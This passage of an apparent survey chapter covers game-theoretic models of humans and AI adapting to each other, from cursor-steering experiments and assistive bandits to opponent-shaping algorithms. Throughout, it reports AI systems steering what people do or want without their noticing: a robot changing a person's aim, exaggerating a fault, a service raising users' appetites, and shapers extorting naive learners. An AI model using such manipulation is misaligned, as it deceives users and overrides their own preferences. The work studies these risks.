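Following can be better for both sides. Suppose a bank predicts how well applicants will repay from a single feature with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The true relationship has a slope of 1, so the bank's prediction for an honest applicant should equal the feature. Applicants can inflate the feature by up to 2. If they all inflate it by $\mu$ and the bank then fits a line through the origin, its best slope is $1/(1+\mu^2)$. The inflation therefore adds $\mu/(1+\mu^2)$ to each applicant's score.

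- If the bank leads, it expects applicants to inflate the feature by the full 2 whatever positive slope it picks, so it picks 0.2. Each applicant's score rises by 0.4, and the bank's avoidable loss from prediction errors is 0.4.
- If the applicants lead, they inflate it by only 1, because inflating it more would make the bank trust the feature too little. The bank's slope is 0.5, each score rises by 0.5 and the bank's avoidable loss falls to 0.25.

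The example assumes that the bank's line passes through the origin and that the applicants act as a single player. Either assumption may fail in practice. If the line could have an intercept, the bank could subtract the inflation from everyone's score, and the applicants would gain nothing. If the applicants acted separately, each would rather inflate the feature by 2, because one person hardly affects the bank's model. Drivers who log off together have the same problem, since each would earn more by staying on while the others wait.

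Zrnic and colleagues prove a similar result for a classifier that sorts people into two groups, where only those who belong in the lower group can inflate their features. Neither side is ever worse off when the people being classified lead, and in some simulations both are better off.

A player that reacts quickly can still lead. The machine that steered people to zero reacted to them immediately, by moving to about 5/11 of their position. It led because it kept its rule fixed during each trial and revised it slowly between trials. A recommender can likewise follow and lead at once. Its feed may respond to a click within minutes, so a user who understands it can lead by shaping what they see, as the horror fan who skipped every comedy did. But the company may revise the rule behind the feed every few months to increase engagement, and the user then follows the company. Users can influence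 even this slower process, and *Deep mechanism design* (2025) warns that people who know their behaviour will train a system may try to sway its final policy.

### From cursors to preferences and conversation

The participants' preferences could not change in these experiments because the experimenters assigned them, building the preference parameter $\theta$ into the height of the bar. The results are therefore evidence that a machine can influence what people do, but not that it can influence what they want. They also show that a machine can steer people to its own optimum while $\theta$ stays the same, so an auditor who checked whether people were making the best choices available to them would find nothing wrong.

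The machine's method should carry over to other settings more easily than the precise equilibria do. The machine compares two slightly different rules and keeps the more profitable one, as companies do when they test two versions of a product on their users. This works if the company can measure its own results and people respond consistently, even if no one understands why they respond. In *Dynamics of Multi-Agent Learning Under Bounded Rationality*, a thesis that includes the cursor experiments, Chasnov (2024) warns that capable AI systems may discover ways to influence people without their noticing.

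A major difference from the experiment is how quickly people get feedback. The bar showed participants within a fraction of a second how well they were doing. Someone who asks a chatbot for career advice may not find out for years whether it was good, and will never see what would have happened with different advice. The argument that people end up leading a fast machine depends on them experiencing the consequences of its reactions. If those consequences come too late, people must rely on what looks good at the moment, much like the participants with the map of nearby costs.

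People also respond to what kind of partner they think they have, and they had little chance to judge this when the machine was hidden. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, 1,152 students played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with either other people or AI agents based on language models. In this game, each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. Agents that behaved fairly overcame people's usual reluctance to cooperate with machines, but selfish and altruistic agents did not. A cost function with only $h$ and $m$ can't explain why people would respond less well to an altruistic partner than to a fair one.

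The equilibria also assume that people minimise their expected cost. Waldner, Kungurtsev and Ashimosi (2026), in *Noncooperative Human AI Agent Dynamics*, instead simulate humans using prospect theory. In this theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and losses typically count a little over twice as much as gains. Under prospect theory, some games have no Nash equilibrium in the usual sense. The reference point can also move with experience, so how a person judges an outcome may depend on what an AI has led them to expect. This could not happen in the experiments, because the bar's meaning stayed fixed throughout.

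The results are likely to apply most directly to devices that respond continuously to the body. Madduri's *Modeling and Shaping Human-Machine Interactions in Closed-loop, Co-adaptive Neural Interfaces* (2024) uses game theory to study interfaces that turn signals from the body into commands while both the user and the software adapt. Even with such devices, the user's cost function has to be estimated. In *Model predictive game control for personalized and targeted interactive assistance* (2026), a robot helped 20 people with a wrist movement while software estimated the cost function behind each person's movements. For a typical participant, the estimate settled within about 20 seconds. The estimate describes how that person behaves with that robot, so a different way of assisting might produce a different estimate even if the person's aims were the same.

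The same physical task can have a different outcome when two people make the decisions instead of one. Braun, Ortega and Wolpert (2009), in *Nash Equilibria in Multi-Agent Motor Interactions*, found that pairs of people playing a physical version of the prisoner's dilemma mostly ended up at the Nash equilibrium. People who played both sides, one with each hand, reached the cooperative solution.

### Could people win by reasoning one level higher?

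Chasnov and colleagues suggest that people could reduce the machine's advantage by reasoning, as it does, about rules instead of individual actions. They add that this could start the same endless regress as beliefs about beliefs, although they saw no sign of it in their experiments.

Their own game suggests a simpler defence. The machine that adjusted its rule could steer people only because they moved when the rule changed. Suppose a participant had kept the cursor at 0.2 from the start, whatever happened to the bar. With $h$ fixed there, the machine's cost under the rule $m = Lh$ is

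$$0.04\left(\tfrac{1}{2}L^2 - L + 1\right),$$

which is lowest at $L = 1$, where the machine began. It would have had almost no reason to change its rule, and the participant's cost would have stayed at about 0.080. No further reasoning by the machine would have helped it, because matching the human is its best response to someone who won't move.

Holding out has a higher cost once the machine has succeeded. If $L$ has already fallen to 5/11, a person who returns to 0.2 incurs a cost of 0.112 instead of 0.096. With the experiment's step size, $L$ moves 8 per cent of the way back to 1 after each pair of trials. The person's cost would stay above 0.096 for the first eight pairs, then fall below it and eventually approach 0.080. The experiment lasted only ten pairs, so a participant who started holding out halfway through would have gained nothing.

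Commitment protects the person here, and depth of reasoning matters only because it helps them work out where to hold firm. If the machine's designers fixed $L$ at 5/11 permanently, the same person would lose 0.112 in every trial without changing $L$. Similarly, a company with millions of users has no reason to revise its rule because a single user holds out, so users would have to act together, as the drivers did.

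Experiments with a competitive game also suggest that deeper reasoning has limited benefits. *Belief over Reward in Human and AI Competition*, by Griessinger, Coricelli and Khamassi, used a game in which both players earn the same at equilibrium. At that equilibrium, players in one role choose the option with their highest possible payoff most often, two-thirds of the time, while players in the other role have to resist that option and choose it least often. When 64 people played against each other for 100 rounds at a time, only 15 per cent of those in the harder role outscored their opponents.

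Griessinger and colleagues estimated how deeply each player reasoned by fitting models to their choices. In the simplest model, a player repeats choices that were rewarded. In a deeper one, the player predicts the opponent's moves from past ones, and in the deepest, the player also considers how the opponent will react to the player's own moves. In the harder role, people who reasoned more deeply lost by smaller margins but did not earn significantly more. Another 76 people then played against two adaptive algorithms with different depths of reasoning. People in the easier role earned more against the shallower algorithm, while those in the harder role earned about the same against both.

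*Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision making* (2025) finds that people's ability to respond optimally and to reason about others depends on how complex the game is. A person who works out a machine's strategy in a two-option game may therefore fail to do so in a long conversation.

Resisting is even harder if the machine can change what the person wants. In the cursor game, a person who holds out for eight pairs of trials still wants the same small bar at the end. But a user who ignores a recommender's suggestions for several weeks may see them often enough to start liking them, and then has no reason to keep resisting.

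## Humans who learn from the AI

People who work with an AI system can form new beliefs, gain new skills or get a better idea of what they like. An AI can plan for these changes if it has an accurate model of how the person learns. But the model may be wrong, and a common mistake is to assume that the person has nothing left to learn.

### Learning only what the robot reveals

In an experiment by Nikolaidis, Nath and colleagues (2017), in *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration*, a person and a robot cleared a table together. The person could put cups in a bin, and the robot could pick up one or two bottles. But the robot might knock the bin off the table while reaching for the nearer bottle, and it couldn't lift the farther bottle while that was full of water. People did not know either fact at the start. Both players wanted as many objects as possible in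 the bins:

| Robot's action | Person clears cups | Person also moves bin | Person also moves bin and empties bottle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay idle | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Pick up nearer bottle | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Pick up both bottles | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The robot knows these payoffs, $R$. The person makes a best response to the robot's action according to the payoffs they believe in, $R^H$, and starts out thinking that clearing the cups is enough. If the robot chooses row $i$, the person's beliefs about that row then change as follows:

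$$R^H_{t+1}(i,\cdot) = \begin{cases} R(i,\cdot) & \text{with probability } \alpha, \\ R^H_t(i,\cdot) & \text{with probability } 1-\alpha. \end{cases}$$

The other rows stay the same. Nikolaidis and colleagues call this partial adaptation. For example, a person who watches the robot knock over the bin learns nothing about the bottle it can't lift.

With three rounds and $\alpha = 0.9$, the robot should try to pick up both bottles from the start. Its expected rewards are 0, 3.6 and 3.96, for a total of 7.56. An earlier model assumed complete adaptation, in which any action can teach the person the whole table. A robot that plans with this model picks up the nearer bottle first, because that earns 1 instead of 0 and, under the model's assumption, teaches just as much. The model predicts a total of 8.56, but if people learn only the row they see, the expected total is 4.6.

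Sixty people took part. Teams whose robot assumed partial adaptation earned 42 per cent more than teams whose robot assumed complete adaptation, and 52 per cent more when the robot could find out after each round whether the person had learned. The model predicts a larger gap, but some people emptied the bottle without seeing the robot fail to lift it. Fewer people than expected also learned from one failure, about 73 per cent instead of 90.

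A robot that assumed people already knew all the payoffs would also try to pick up both bottles immediately, so in a three-round task it would choose the best policy by luck. In a two-round task it would expect a payoff of 8 but get 3.6, less than the 4 the team would get if the robot stayed idle. A robot that overestimates people's knowledge can therefore be worse than no robot when there is too little time to learn.

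Nikolaidis and colleagues also prove that if a robot can tell what the person has learned, its best policy is to stop teaching once the person knows one row and repeat that row until the end. The robot therefore decides which row the person learns, and the person may never learn about the other rows.

### An internal model of the robot

People also learn skills gradually, from the movements they see and feel. Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning*, give the person an internal model $z$, which may describe how a robot arm moves, what the person is aiming for or how they like to do the task. It changes with everything the person has done and seen:

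$$z_{t+1} = f_L(z_0, x_{0:t+1}, u^H_{0:t}),$$

where $x$ is the state of the world and $u^H$ is the person's action. The person usually chooses the action that looks best according to $z$, with some random error.

The function $f_L$ can take many forms. Tian and colleagues simulated people who adjust $z$ a little after each observation, people who adjust it only after large surprises, and people who use Bayes' rule. To model real people, the researchers trained a neural network on data from 12 volunteers learning to steer a robot arm with hand gestures.

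A simple example shows how a robot can speed up a person's learning. Suppose the robot's arm drifts 1 centimetre to the side whenever it moves. The person starts out expecting no drift, and after each movement corrects their estimate by half the error. Their estimates after the first three movements are 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875 centimetres. If the robot secretly doubles the first drift to 2 centimetres, the person reaches the correct estimate of 1 centimetre after one movement. This works only because they attribute all of the drift to the arm's mechanics, as people do in Tian and colleagues' model.

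The robot in their user study found a similar method. Ten people steered an arm with a simulated fault around four points, and in one condition the robot blended its own commands with theirs to teach them, exaggerating the fault at first. People's commands were significantly closer to the best possible ones in this condition than when they practised alone. Yet they didn't report finding the arm any easier to control or understand, so a survey alone would have missed the robot's influence. All ten had technical backgrounds. Each attempt lasted about a minute, and longer practice might have made the difference more noticeable.

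In one of the simulations, a person wanted to put an object in a tray, not noticing that the tray was full. Tian and colleagues rewarded the robot for getting the object into an empty tray instead and for interfering as little as possible. A robot that treated the person's aim as fixed tried to help for a while, then gave up and carried out the person's commands. A robot that knew how the person learned pushed hard early on, until the person wanted to use the empty tray, and then needed to do little. Changing the person's aim was the most efficient way to achieve the robot's objective, though not part of it, as with Bob and the conspiracy theories. The robot that wrongly assumed the person's aim was fixed was less helpful, but also less able to steer the person.

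### People who are still finding out what they like

A request usually tells an assistant something about a person's preferences. It is weaker evidence if the person is still experimenting. Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019), in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, model this with a bandit problem, in which a player repeatedly chooses among options whose average rewards they don't know. In each round:

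1. The person requests an option.
2. The assistant chooses an option, which may be a different one.
3. The person sees which option it was and experiences the reward. The assistant never sees the reward.

One simple learning rule is to estimate the value of each option by its average reward so far, and request the option with the highest estimate:

$$\hat{\mu}_k = \frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{\text{rounds with } k} r_t, \qquad h_{t+1} = \arg\max_k \hat{\mu}_k.$$

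Here $n_k$ is the number of times the person has experienced option $k$, $r_t$ is the reward and $h$ is the request.

Suppose an assistant makes someone's tea each morning. The familiar tea is always worth 0.5. A new blend is worth 1 on 70 per cent of mornings and 0 on the others, so it is better on average. The person starts by asking for the new blend. The assistant is designed to assume that the person already knows what they like but sometimes misspeaks, so it serves whichever tea they have requested most often and follows the latest request if there is a tie.

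The first cup of the blend disappoints the person three times in ten. When it does, their estimate for the blend drops to zero and they ask for the familiar tea the next day. The assistant serves it, and neither has a reason to change after that. The person loses an average of 0.2 per cup indefinitely, while each new request seems to confirm the assistant's view of their taste. If the person already knew what they liked, the same assistant would make only a finite number of mistakes on average. Chan and colleagues prove both results in general.

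An assistant that knows the person is learning can serve the blend for the first nine mornings, whatever they ask for. The person will then prefer it 90 per cent of the time, compared with 70 per cent after one cup. If the assistant keeps serving each tea occasionally, but less and less often, the share of mornings with the wrong tea approaches zero. In simulations by Chan and colleagues, the best assistants for learners first explored options for the person, then watched what the person asked for, and finally kept to the best one. Assistants designed for people who already knew their preferences skipped the exploration.

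People who learn less well alone can be easier to help. Suppose that a person enjoys one tea on 70 per cent of mornings and another on 50 per cent. If they repeat their choice after a good cup and switch after a bad one, they will enjoy 62.5 per cent of cups and never improve. But each request reveals whether they enjoyed the last cup, so the assistant can learn which tea is better and bring the share of cups they enjoy close to 70 per cent. A person who responded only to long-run averages might do better alone but reveal less to the assistant.

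### When both sides are learning

Body-machine interfaces turn movements or muscle signals into commands for a device such as a wheelchair or a drone. *The dynamics of motor learning through the formation of internal models* explains that a user's control can improve with practice or deteriorate with illness, so the interface must change too. The user then has to learn to control the interface while it is still learning to interpret their input.

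Madduri's thesis on these interfaces includes a model with only two variables. A target appears one unit to the right of a cursor. Let $E$ be how strongly the user tenses a muscle in response, with negative values meaning that they relax it. Let $D$ be how far right the decoder, the software that interprets the signal, moves the cursor for each unit of tension. The cursor stops at $DE$. Each side wants to reduce the error but also to limit its own effort:

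$$c_E = (1-DE)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}E^2, \qquad c_D = (1-DE)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}D^2.$$

After every attempt, each side adjusts its own variable in the direction that lowers its cost, at a learning rate $\alpha$:

$$E \leftarrow E + \alpha_E\,[2D(1-DE) - E], \qquad D \leftarrow D + \alpha_D\,[2E(1-DE) - D].$$

Both sides stop adjusting at three points. At $E = D = 0.71$, the user tenses to move the cursor right, and at $E = D = -0.71$, they relax to move it right. These two conventions work equally well, and in both the cursor covers half the distance because going further would not be worth the effort. At $E = D = 0$, the cursor does not move. Neither side can gain by changing alone, but this point is unstable because even the slightest shared tendency towards either convention will grow.

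Suppose the user starts at $E = 0.2$ and the decoder at $D = -0.5$, so tensing the muscle moves the cursor the wrong way. If both learning rates are 0.1, the user reverses. $E$ becomes negative after two attempts, and after thirty both variables are close to −0.7. If the decoder's rate is 0.3 and the user's is 0.01, the decoder reverses instead, and both variables end up at 0.71. The convention they reach depends on where they start and how fast each learns.

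A human and an AI that learn too fast may never settle on a convention. Close to either convention, each attempt multiplies the remaining error by $1-2\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the learning rate. Convergence is therefore fastest at a rate of 0.5. At any rate above 1, each correction overshoots and leaves a larger error than before.

In *Predicting and Shaping Human-Machine Interactions in Closed-loop, Co-adaptive Neural Interfaces*, Madduri, Yamagami and colleagues tested a larger version of the model with 14 people, who followed a target on a screen using the muscles of one forearm. They found that the decoder's learning rate affected how well people did, but its starting values did not. The starting values slightly influenced which combination of user and decoder emerged, roughly as expected if several combinations work equally well.

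Changing the penalty on the decoder's effort also changed how much effort users made, without changing their performance. In the two-variable model, reducing this penalty's weight from 0.5 to 0.125 lowers $E$ from 0.71 to 0.61. A setting in the software's cost function can therefore influence what people do, as response speed did in the cursor experiments. In Gillam (2026), *UW research team applies game theory to create a new framework*, senior researcher Sam Burden suggests that rehabilitation devices could use this influence to encourage muscle activity that is hard to produce on instruction.

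The decoder may not need to keep learning. *Encoder-Decoder Optimization for Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Merel, Pianto and colleagues, 2015) shows that, under its model's assumptions, co-adaptation can never beat the best fixed decoder combined with a user who learns optimally. In the example above, fixing $D$ at 0.71 would lead the user to the same result. But a designer may not know the best decoder for a particular user in advance, and users whose abilities change may need a different one later.

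### People and models that learn from each other's beliefs

The same kind of loop can form when a language model learns from what people write and people learn from its answers. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that this loop may eventually entrench false beliefs in a whole population.

In their mathematical model, $N-1$ people and one AI estimate an unknown number $\mu$. Everyone takes new measurements in every round, with random errors. Each person also hears the AI's estimate, and the AI hears everyone's. Let $p$ be the confidence justified by a player's own measurements and $q$ their total confidence. Then

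$$q^H_{t+1} = p^H_{t+1} + \lambda_2\, q^A_t, \qquad q^A_{t+1} = p^A_{t+1} + \lambda_1 \sum_{\text{people}} q^H_t,$$

where $\lambda_2$ is how much people trust the AI and $\lambda_1$ is how much the AI trusts each person. Estimates are averages weighted by these confidences.

Each person mistakenly treats the AI's estimate as independent evidence, although it includes what that person told the AI earlier. The AI makes the same mistake about people's estimates, so both count the same measurements repeatedly. Over two rounds, confidence passes from the AI to the people and back, and is multiplied by $(N-1)\lambda_1\lambda_2$. If this factor is at most 1, everyone's estimate still converges to the truth, because new measurements eventually outweigh the repeated ones. If it is greater than 1, the group settles on a false value with certainty.

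With 100 people and trust of 0.11 in each direction, the multiplier is 1.21. After 100 rounds, the confidence from the first round has grown about 14,000-fold, even without any new measurements. The random errors in the first few measurements then matter more than anything people observe later. Each side needs to give the other's claims only about a tenth of the weight it gives its own. However, Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people may trust a source less when it draws on a larger group, and that fact-checking or knowledge the AI gets from elsewhere could weaken the loop. (A single user and a chatbot can also fall into a spiral of growing confidence, as a later section explains.)

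The researchers also simulated the loop in ordinary language. One hundred agents based on a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, began with differing opinions on contentious topics from Reddit. They repeatedly consulted an "authority", which was the same model summarising the agents' own views. On one topic, opinions started in two camps and were extremely concentrated after 200 rounds. This shows that the loop can produce agreement, but it doesn't show how readily real people would give in to it, because the researchers had told the agents how much to trust the authority.

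The evidence from real users is mixed. In WildChat, a collection of conversations with OpenAI's GPT models, the variety of concepts in people's messages dropped suddenly after the release of some new versions and stayed lower. In other cases, variety increased over time. A new version may also change which tasks people bring to it, so less varied messages don't necessarily mean less varied beliefs.

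### Strategies that people keep after the machine has gone

Some of what people learn from machines is worth keeping. In *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026) asked 1,155 people to choose ten moves through networks of points, winning or losing a certain amount with each move. Always taking the best immediate reward could earn at most 2,000. Accepting three early losses of 50 gave access to moves worth 400 and could earn up to 2,650.

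The researchers formed 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In half of them, three of the players in the first generation were AI agents that had discovered the better strategy by practising on 1,000 networks. Each player in a later generation saw the average scores of five players from the previous generation, chose one to learn from and watched their moves. They knew that some players might be machines but not which ones.

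Only one of the 600 people in the human-only populations discovered the strategy. In nine of the 15 mixed populations, which started with machines, at least some people used it in every later generation. In the other six, people learned it but it later died out. In each later generation of the mixed populations, 30 to 50 per cent of players described the strategy in writing, although nobody would pass their description on. Every network was new to the player, so copying a remembered sequence of moves would not have worked.

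The machines did not learn from people during the experiment, so it lacked the feedback loop in Qiu and colleagues' model. The strategy spread because players had a reliable score to go by. About 87 per cent of them chose the best-scoring demonstrator available, and in this game a better score meant a better strategy. In simulations by Brinkmann and colleagues, good strategies neither spread nor lasted when scores were very noisy or people gave them too little attention. In their pilot experiments, people discovered simple strategies without help and couldn't pass on very complicated ones.

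### Learning something true

People in all these examples end up agreeing more with a machine or with each other, so we can't tell from agreement alone whether they have learned something true. A better test is whether they would have reached different strategies or answers if the facts had been different. Brinkmann and colleagues' players pass this test because, if early losses had not led to larger gains, the machines' strategy would have scored badly and few people would have chosen to learn from it. A group above the threshold in Qiu and colleagues' model fails, because repeated runs with the same $\mu$ lead to different answers.

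The users of the faulty robot arm are a harder case. They became better at controlling it partly because the robot had exaggerated the fault. In the simple version, the person's estimate is correct only because the robot stops exaggerating after one movement. If it doubled the drift in every movement, the person would come to believe the drift was 2 centimetres. A robot with other aims could use the same learning rule to teach people something false. The next section covers algorithms that exploit learning rules in this way.

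With muscle interfaces, the rule linking muscle activity to cursor movement may not exist before the user starts learning it. A user can correctly learn that relaxing moves the cursor right, but this is true only because the user and the decoder both adapted to it.

Whether a change in behaviour counts as a change in preferences depends on what the modeller assumes stays fixed. Tian and colleagues point out that a person who switches trays might have wanted the same thing all along and changed only their plan for getting it. Chan and colleagues assume that how much a person values each option never changes, so someone who drinks a new tea for nine mornings can only find out whether they like it. In reality, drinking the tea might also make them like it, and their requests would look the same either way.

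One could give two groups the teas in opposite orders, until everyone had drunk plenty of both. If the groups still had different preferences, the order would probably have shaped their tastes. But if they had the same preferences, both might have acquired a taste for the blend by drinking it. Comparing them with people who had never tried the blend wouldn't show whether this had happened, because those people don't yet know whether they like it.

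## Opponent shaping as a model of an AI steering a human learner

An AI that can predict how a person learns can choose its actions partly for their effect on what the person learns next. Researchers call this opponent shaping, although the "opponent" can also be a partner. They developed it for games between learning programs, so most of the evidence is about machines shaping other machines. How well that evidence applies to people depends on how closely people resemble those programs.

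### Looking one learning step ahead

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced a learning rule, LOLA, for a player facing a naive learner, who raises their own payoff step by step as if the other player were fixed. Let $x$ determine the AI's policy and $y$ the human's, and let $V_A$ and $V_H$ be their payoffs. If the human is a naive learner with learning rate $\eta$, their next step is

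$$\Delta y = \eta\, \frac{\partial V_H}{\partial y}.$$

A naive AI would try to increase $V_A(x, y)$. A LOLA agent tries to increase $V_A(x, y + \Delta y)$, its payoff after the human has taken that step. For small steps this is approximately

$$V_A(x, y) + \Delta y\, \frac{\partial V_A}{\partial y}.$$

The AI then differentiates this with respect to $x$, taking into account that $\Delta y$ depends on $x$ too. The result is the direction in which it changes its policy:

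$$\underbrace{\frac{\partial V_A}{\partial x}}_{\text{naive learning}} + \underbrace{\eta\, \frac{\partial^2 V_H}{\partial x\, \partial y}\, \frac{\partial V_A}{\partial y}}_{\text{shaping}}.$$

The shaping term is how much the AI can redirect the human's learning, multiplied by how much the AI gains when the human's policy changes. It is zero if the human doesn't learn, if the AI can't affect the direction of that learning, or if the AI's payoff doesn't depend on what the human does.

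The full derivative has one more term, $\Delta y\, \partial^2 V_A / \partial x\, \partial y$, because the human's step may also change how much the AI gains from changing $x$. Foerster and colleagues left it out to focus on shaping. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) restores it because LOLA agents can fail to converge without it.

### A habit that drifts

An example with invented payoffs shows what the shaping term does. A video service chooses $x$, how sensational its recommendations are. The user has a habitual appetite for sensational videos, $y$, which starts at 0. The service earns more from users with a bigger appetite, but sensational recommendations put off advertisers, so its payoff is $y - x^2/2$. The user likes recommendations that match their appetite, so their payoff is $-(y-x)^2/2$. Their learning step is then $\eta(x - y)$, which moves their appetite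 a fraction $\eta$ of the way towards $x$.

- A naive service sees only that raising $x$ costs money. It chooses $x = 0$, and the habit stays at 0.
- A service that looks one step ahead maximises $y + \eta(x-y) - x^2/2$. The shaping term is $\eta$, so it chooses $x = \eta$, and the habit follows.
- A leader that foresees full adjustment knows that $y$ will eventually equal $x$. It maximises $x - x^2/2$ and chooses $x = 1$.

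The table shows where each of them ends up if $\eta$ is 0.1:

| Service | Final $x$ and $y$ | Service's payoff | User's payoff | User's payoff if judged by the original habit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One-step shaper | 0.1 | 0.095 | 0 | −0.005 |
| Leader | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |

The user's payoff is zero in all three cases because the habit has come to match the recommendations. A satisfaction survey would therefore find no difference between a user whose appetite never changed and one whose appetite the service had raised to 1. If we treat $y$ as the preference parameter $\theta$, real-time reward had the same problem in the story of Bob. The drift is visible only in the last column or in a comparison with the naive service.

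### Shaping over a whole learning history

The one-step shaper gains much less than the leader because it ignores everything after the user's next step. Suppose the service instead maximises its total payoff over a fixed period. Raising $x$ by a small amount today raises the habit by $\eta$ times that amount at the next step, by $\eta(1-\eta)$ times it at the one after, and so on. When $n$ steps are still to come, these effects add up to

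$$1 - (1-\eta)^n,$$

and this is also the best choice of $x$. With $\eta = 0.1$, the service should choose 0.99 when 50 steps remain, 0.65 when ten remain, 0.1 when one remains and 0 at the end. It behaves almost like the leader for most of the period, then stops investing in a habit that it won't have time to profit from.

Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, turn this long view into a game of its own. Each step of their "meta-game" is a whole episode of the original game, such as many rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. The state consists of both players' current policies, the shaper's action is to choose its policy for the next episode, and the other player learns between episodes. If $\phi^A_t$ and $\phi^H_t$ are the two policies in episode $t$, the shaper maximises its total earnings over all episodes:

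$$J = \sum_{t=0}^{T} r_t(\phi^A_t, \phi^H_t).$$

M-FOS does not need a formula for how the other player learns. It tries different ways of playing over many complete learning histories and keeps those that earn high payoffs. LOLA, by contrast, needs the other player's learning rule and payoffs to calculate its shaping term.

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, M-FOS learned to extort naive learners. Each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the other gets −3. An extortioner responds to the other player's moves so that its average gain over mutual defection is a fixed multiple of the other's gain. If the multiple is three, for example, a learner that always cooperates averages −1.57 and the extortioner averages −0.71. Mutual defection would give the learner −2, so a learner that improves its own payoff step by step ends up cooperating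 with the player exploiting it.

What a shaper learns also depends on its training partners. *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (2024) notes that M-FOS commonly learns to exploit when it trains against naive learners and to reciprocate when it trains against another M-FOS agent. Lu and colleagues got reciprocation by starting with naive learners and gradually replacing them with copies of the shaper. This suggests that a company should be wary of training an assistant only with simulated users who never think about the assistant, because the assistant may then get more reward by exploiting them.

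*Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (Khan, Willi and colleagues, 2024) simplifies M-FOS by giving the shaper a single neural network with two kinds of memory. *History* records what has happened in the current episode, which the shaper needs to reward or punish the other player. *Context* records how the other player has changed between episodes. For the video service, history would include whether the user skipped the last video, and context would include how their taste has developed over months. The network, called Shaper, keeps its memory throughout a trial of several episodes, and researchers update its parameters only when the trial ends.

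### When shaping makes both players better off

Shaping can also help the learner. When Foerster and colleagues paired two naive learners in the prisoner's dilemma, both ended up defecting, with an average payoff of −1.98. Two LOLA agents averaged −1.06, usually by learning tit-for-tat (cooperating first, then copying the other player's last move). When a LOLA agent played a naive learner, the LOLA agent averaged −1.28 and the naive learner −1.54. The LOLA agent did better of the two, but the naive learner still did better than it would have against another naive learner.

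How well the naive learner does depends heavily on the game. Khan and colleagues tested Shaper in the Coin Game, where players gain a point for every coin they collect and lose two points whenever the other player takes a coin of their colour. Shaper averaged 4.63 points per episode, while the naive learner lost 3.35. In a more complicated version of the prisoner's dilemma, in which cooperating takes a series of moves, Shaper averaged 22.4 and the naive learner 21.5. Pairs without a shaper got less than 7 each.

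Advantage Alignment makes the link between shaping and reciprocity explicit. A player's advantage, $A$, is how much better an action turns out for that player than they could expect on average in the same situation. Ordinary reinforcement learning makes an action more likely if the agent's own advantage is positive. Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, replace the AI's advantage at time $t$ with

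$$A^*_t = A^A_t + \beta\gamma \left( \sum_{k<t} \gamma^{t-k} A^A_k \right) A^H_t.$$

Here $\gamma$ discounts more distant rewards, $\beta$ measures how strongly the other player responds to payoffs, and the sum describes how well the interaction has gone for the AI so far. Suppose $\beta\gamma$ is 0.5, and an action would lower the AI's payoff by 0.3 and raise the human's by 0.5. If the sum is 2, the modified advantage is $-0.3 + 0.5 \times 2 \times 0.5 = 0.2$, so the AI becomes more likely to take the action. If the sum is −2, the modified advantage is −0.8, so the AI becomes less likely to take it.

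In the prisoner's dilemma, this rule produced behaviour close to tit-for-tat. Duque and colleagues prove that LOLA works through a similar product of the two players' advantages, and that adding the new term does not disturb players already at a Nash equilibrium. But the AI has to estimate $A^H$, which requires knowing what the human wants. If the AI has also been changing $\theta$, its "favours" may benefit the human only as judged by preferences the AI helped shape.

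*Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (Duque, Ciuca and colleagues, 2026) applies Advantage Alignment to a simulation in which companies decide how much to spend on limiting climate change. Companies and investors trained with this method ended up with more total wealth than those trained with ordinary methods. However, the researchers first had to make climate spending 70 times as effective as in the original simulation. Without this change, even extreme incentives to invest in greener companies made little difference, so there was no real conflict between private and common interests for shaping to resolve.

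### Language models that shape each other

Earlier shaping algorithms did not suit language models, partly because they required calculations or memory structures that such models lack. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) adapts the approach by describing the past in words. The shaper sees the last round's moves and a running count of outcomes, such as how often both players have cooperated. The other player, a copy of the same model, sees only the last round. They play in sets of 20 rounds, and the other player learns after each set. The shaper learns only after five sets, so its training rewards it for how its play affects what the other player learns.

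In the prisoner's dilemma, two ordinary learners ended up defecting and got 1 point each per round. When a shaper played a learner, the shaper got 3.96 and the learner 0.10. The learner would have got at least 1 by always defecting, so this is worse for it than extortion, which leaves the victim some reason to cooperate. The shaper cooperated often at first, soon cut back to a level that still kept the learner cooperating, and then slowly cooperated even less. Learners that were more cooperative at the start ended up with slightly less.

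The shaper also won nearly every round of matching pennies, a game in which neither player should have an advantage. In chicken, it consistently forced the other player to swerve. Giving one player a summary of past moves without the delayed learning did not produce these effects, which suggests that the shaper needed to learn from longer stretches of play.

The same method solved a coordination problem called the stag hunt, in which both players do best if they hunt a stag together, but hunting a hare is safer. Nine out of ten pairs of ordinary learners settled on hares, and the average payoff was 1.30. With a shaper, every pair settled on stags, and both players got about 3.96. In a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation gave the shaper its highest payoff, the learner's payoff rose from 1 to 2.86.

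All the players were copies of one small model, gemma-2-2b-it, which chose between two moves by producing a single word or symbol. They could not negotiate, make promises or accuse each other of cheating. Conversation might make shaping easier, because the shaper could explain away its defections, or harder, because the learner could ask about them.

### How much can a learner lose?

Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) study the limits of this kind of exploitation in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*. They ask how much a player, the optimiser, can get from repeatedly playing against a "no-regret" learner. In the long run, such a learner's average payoff is about as good as if it had always played the best single action in hindsight.

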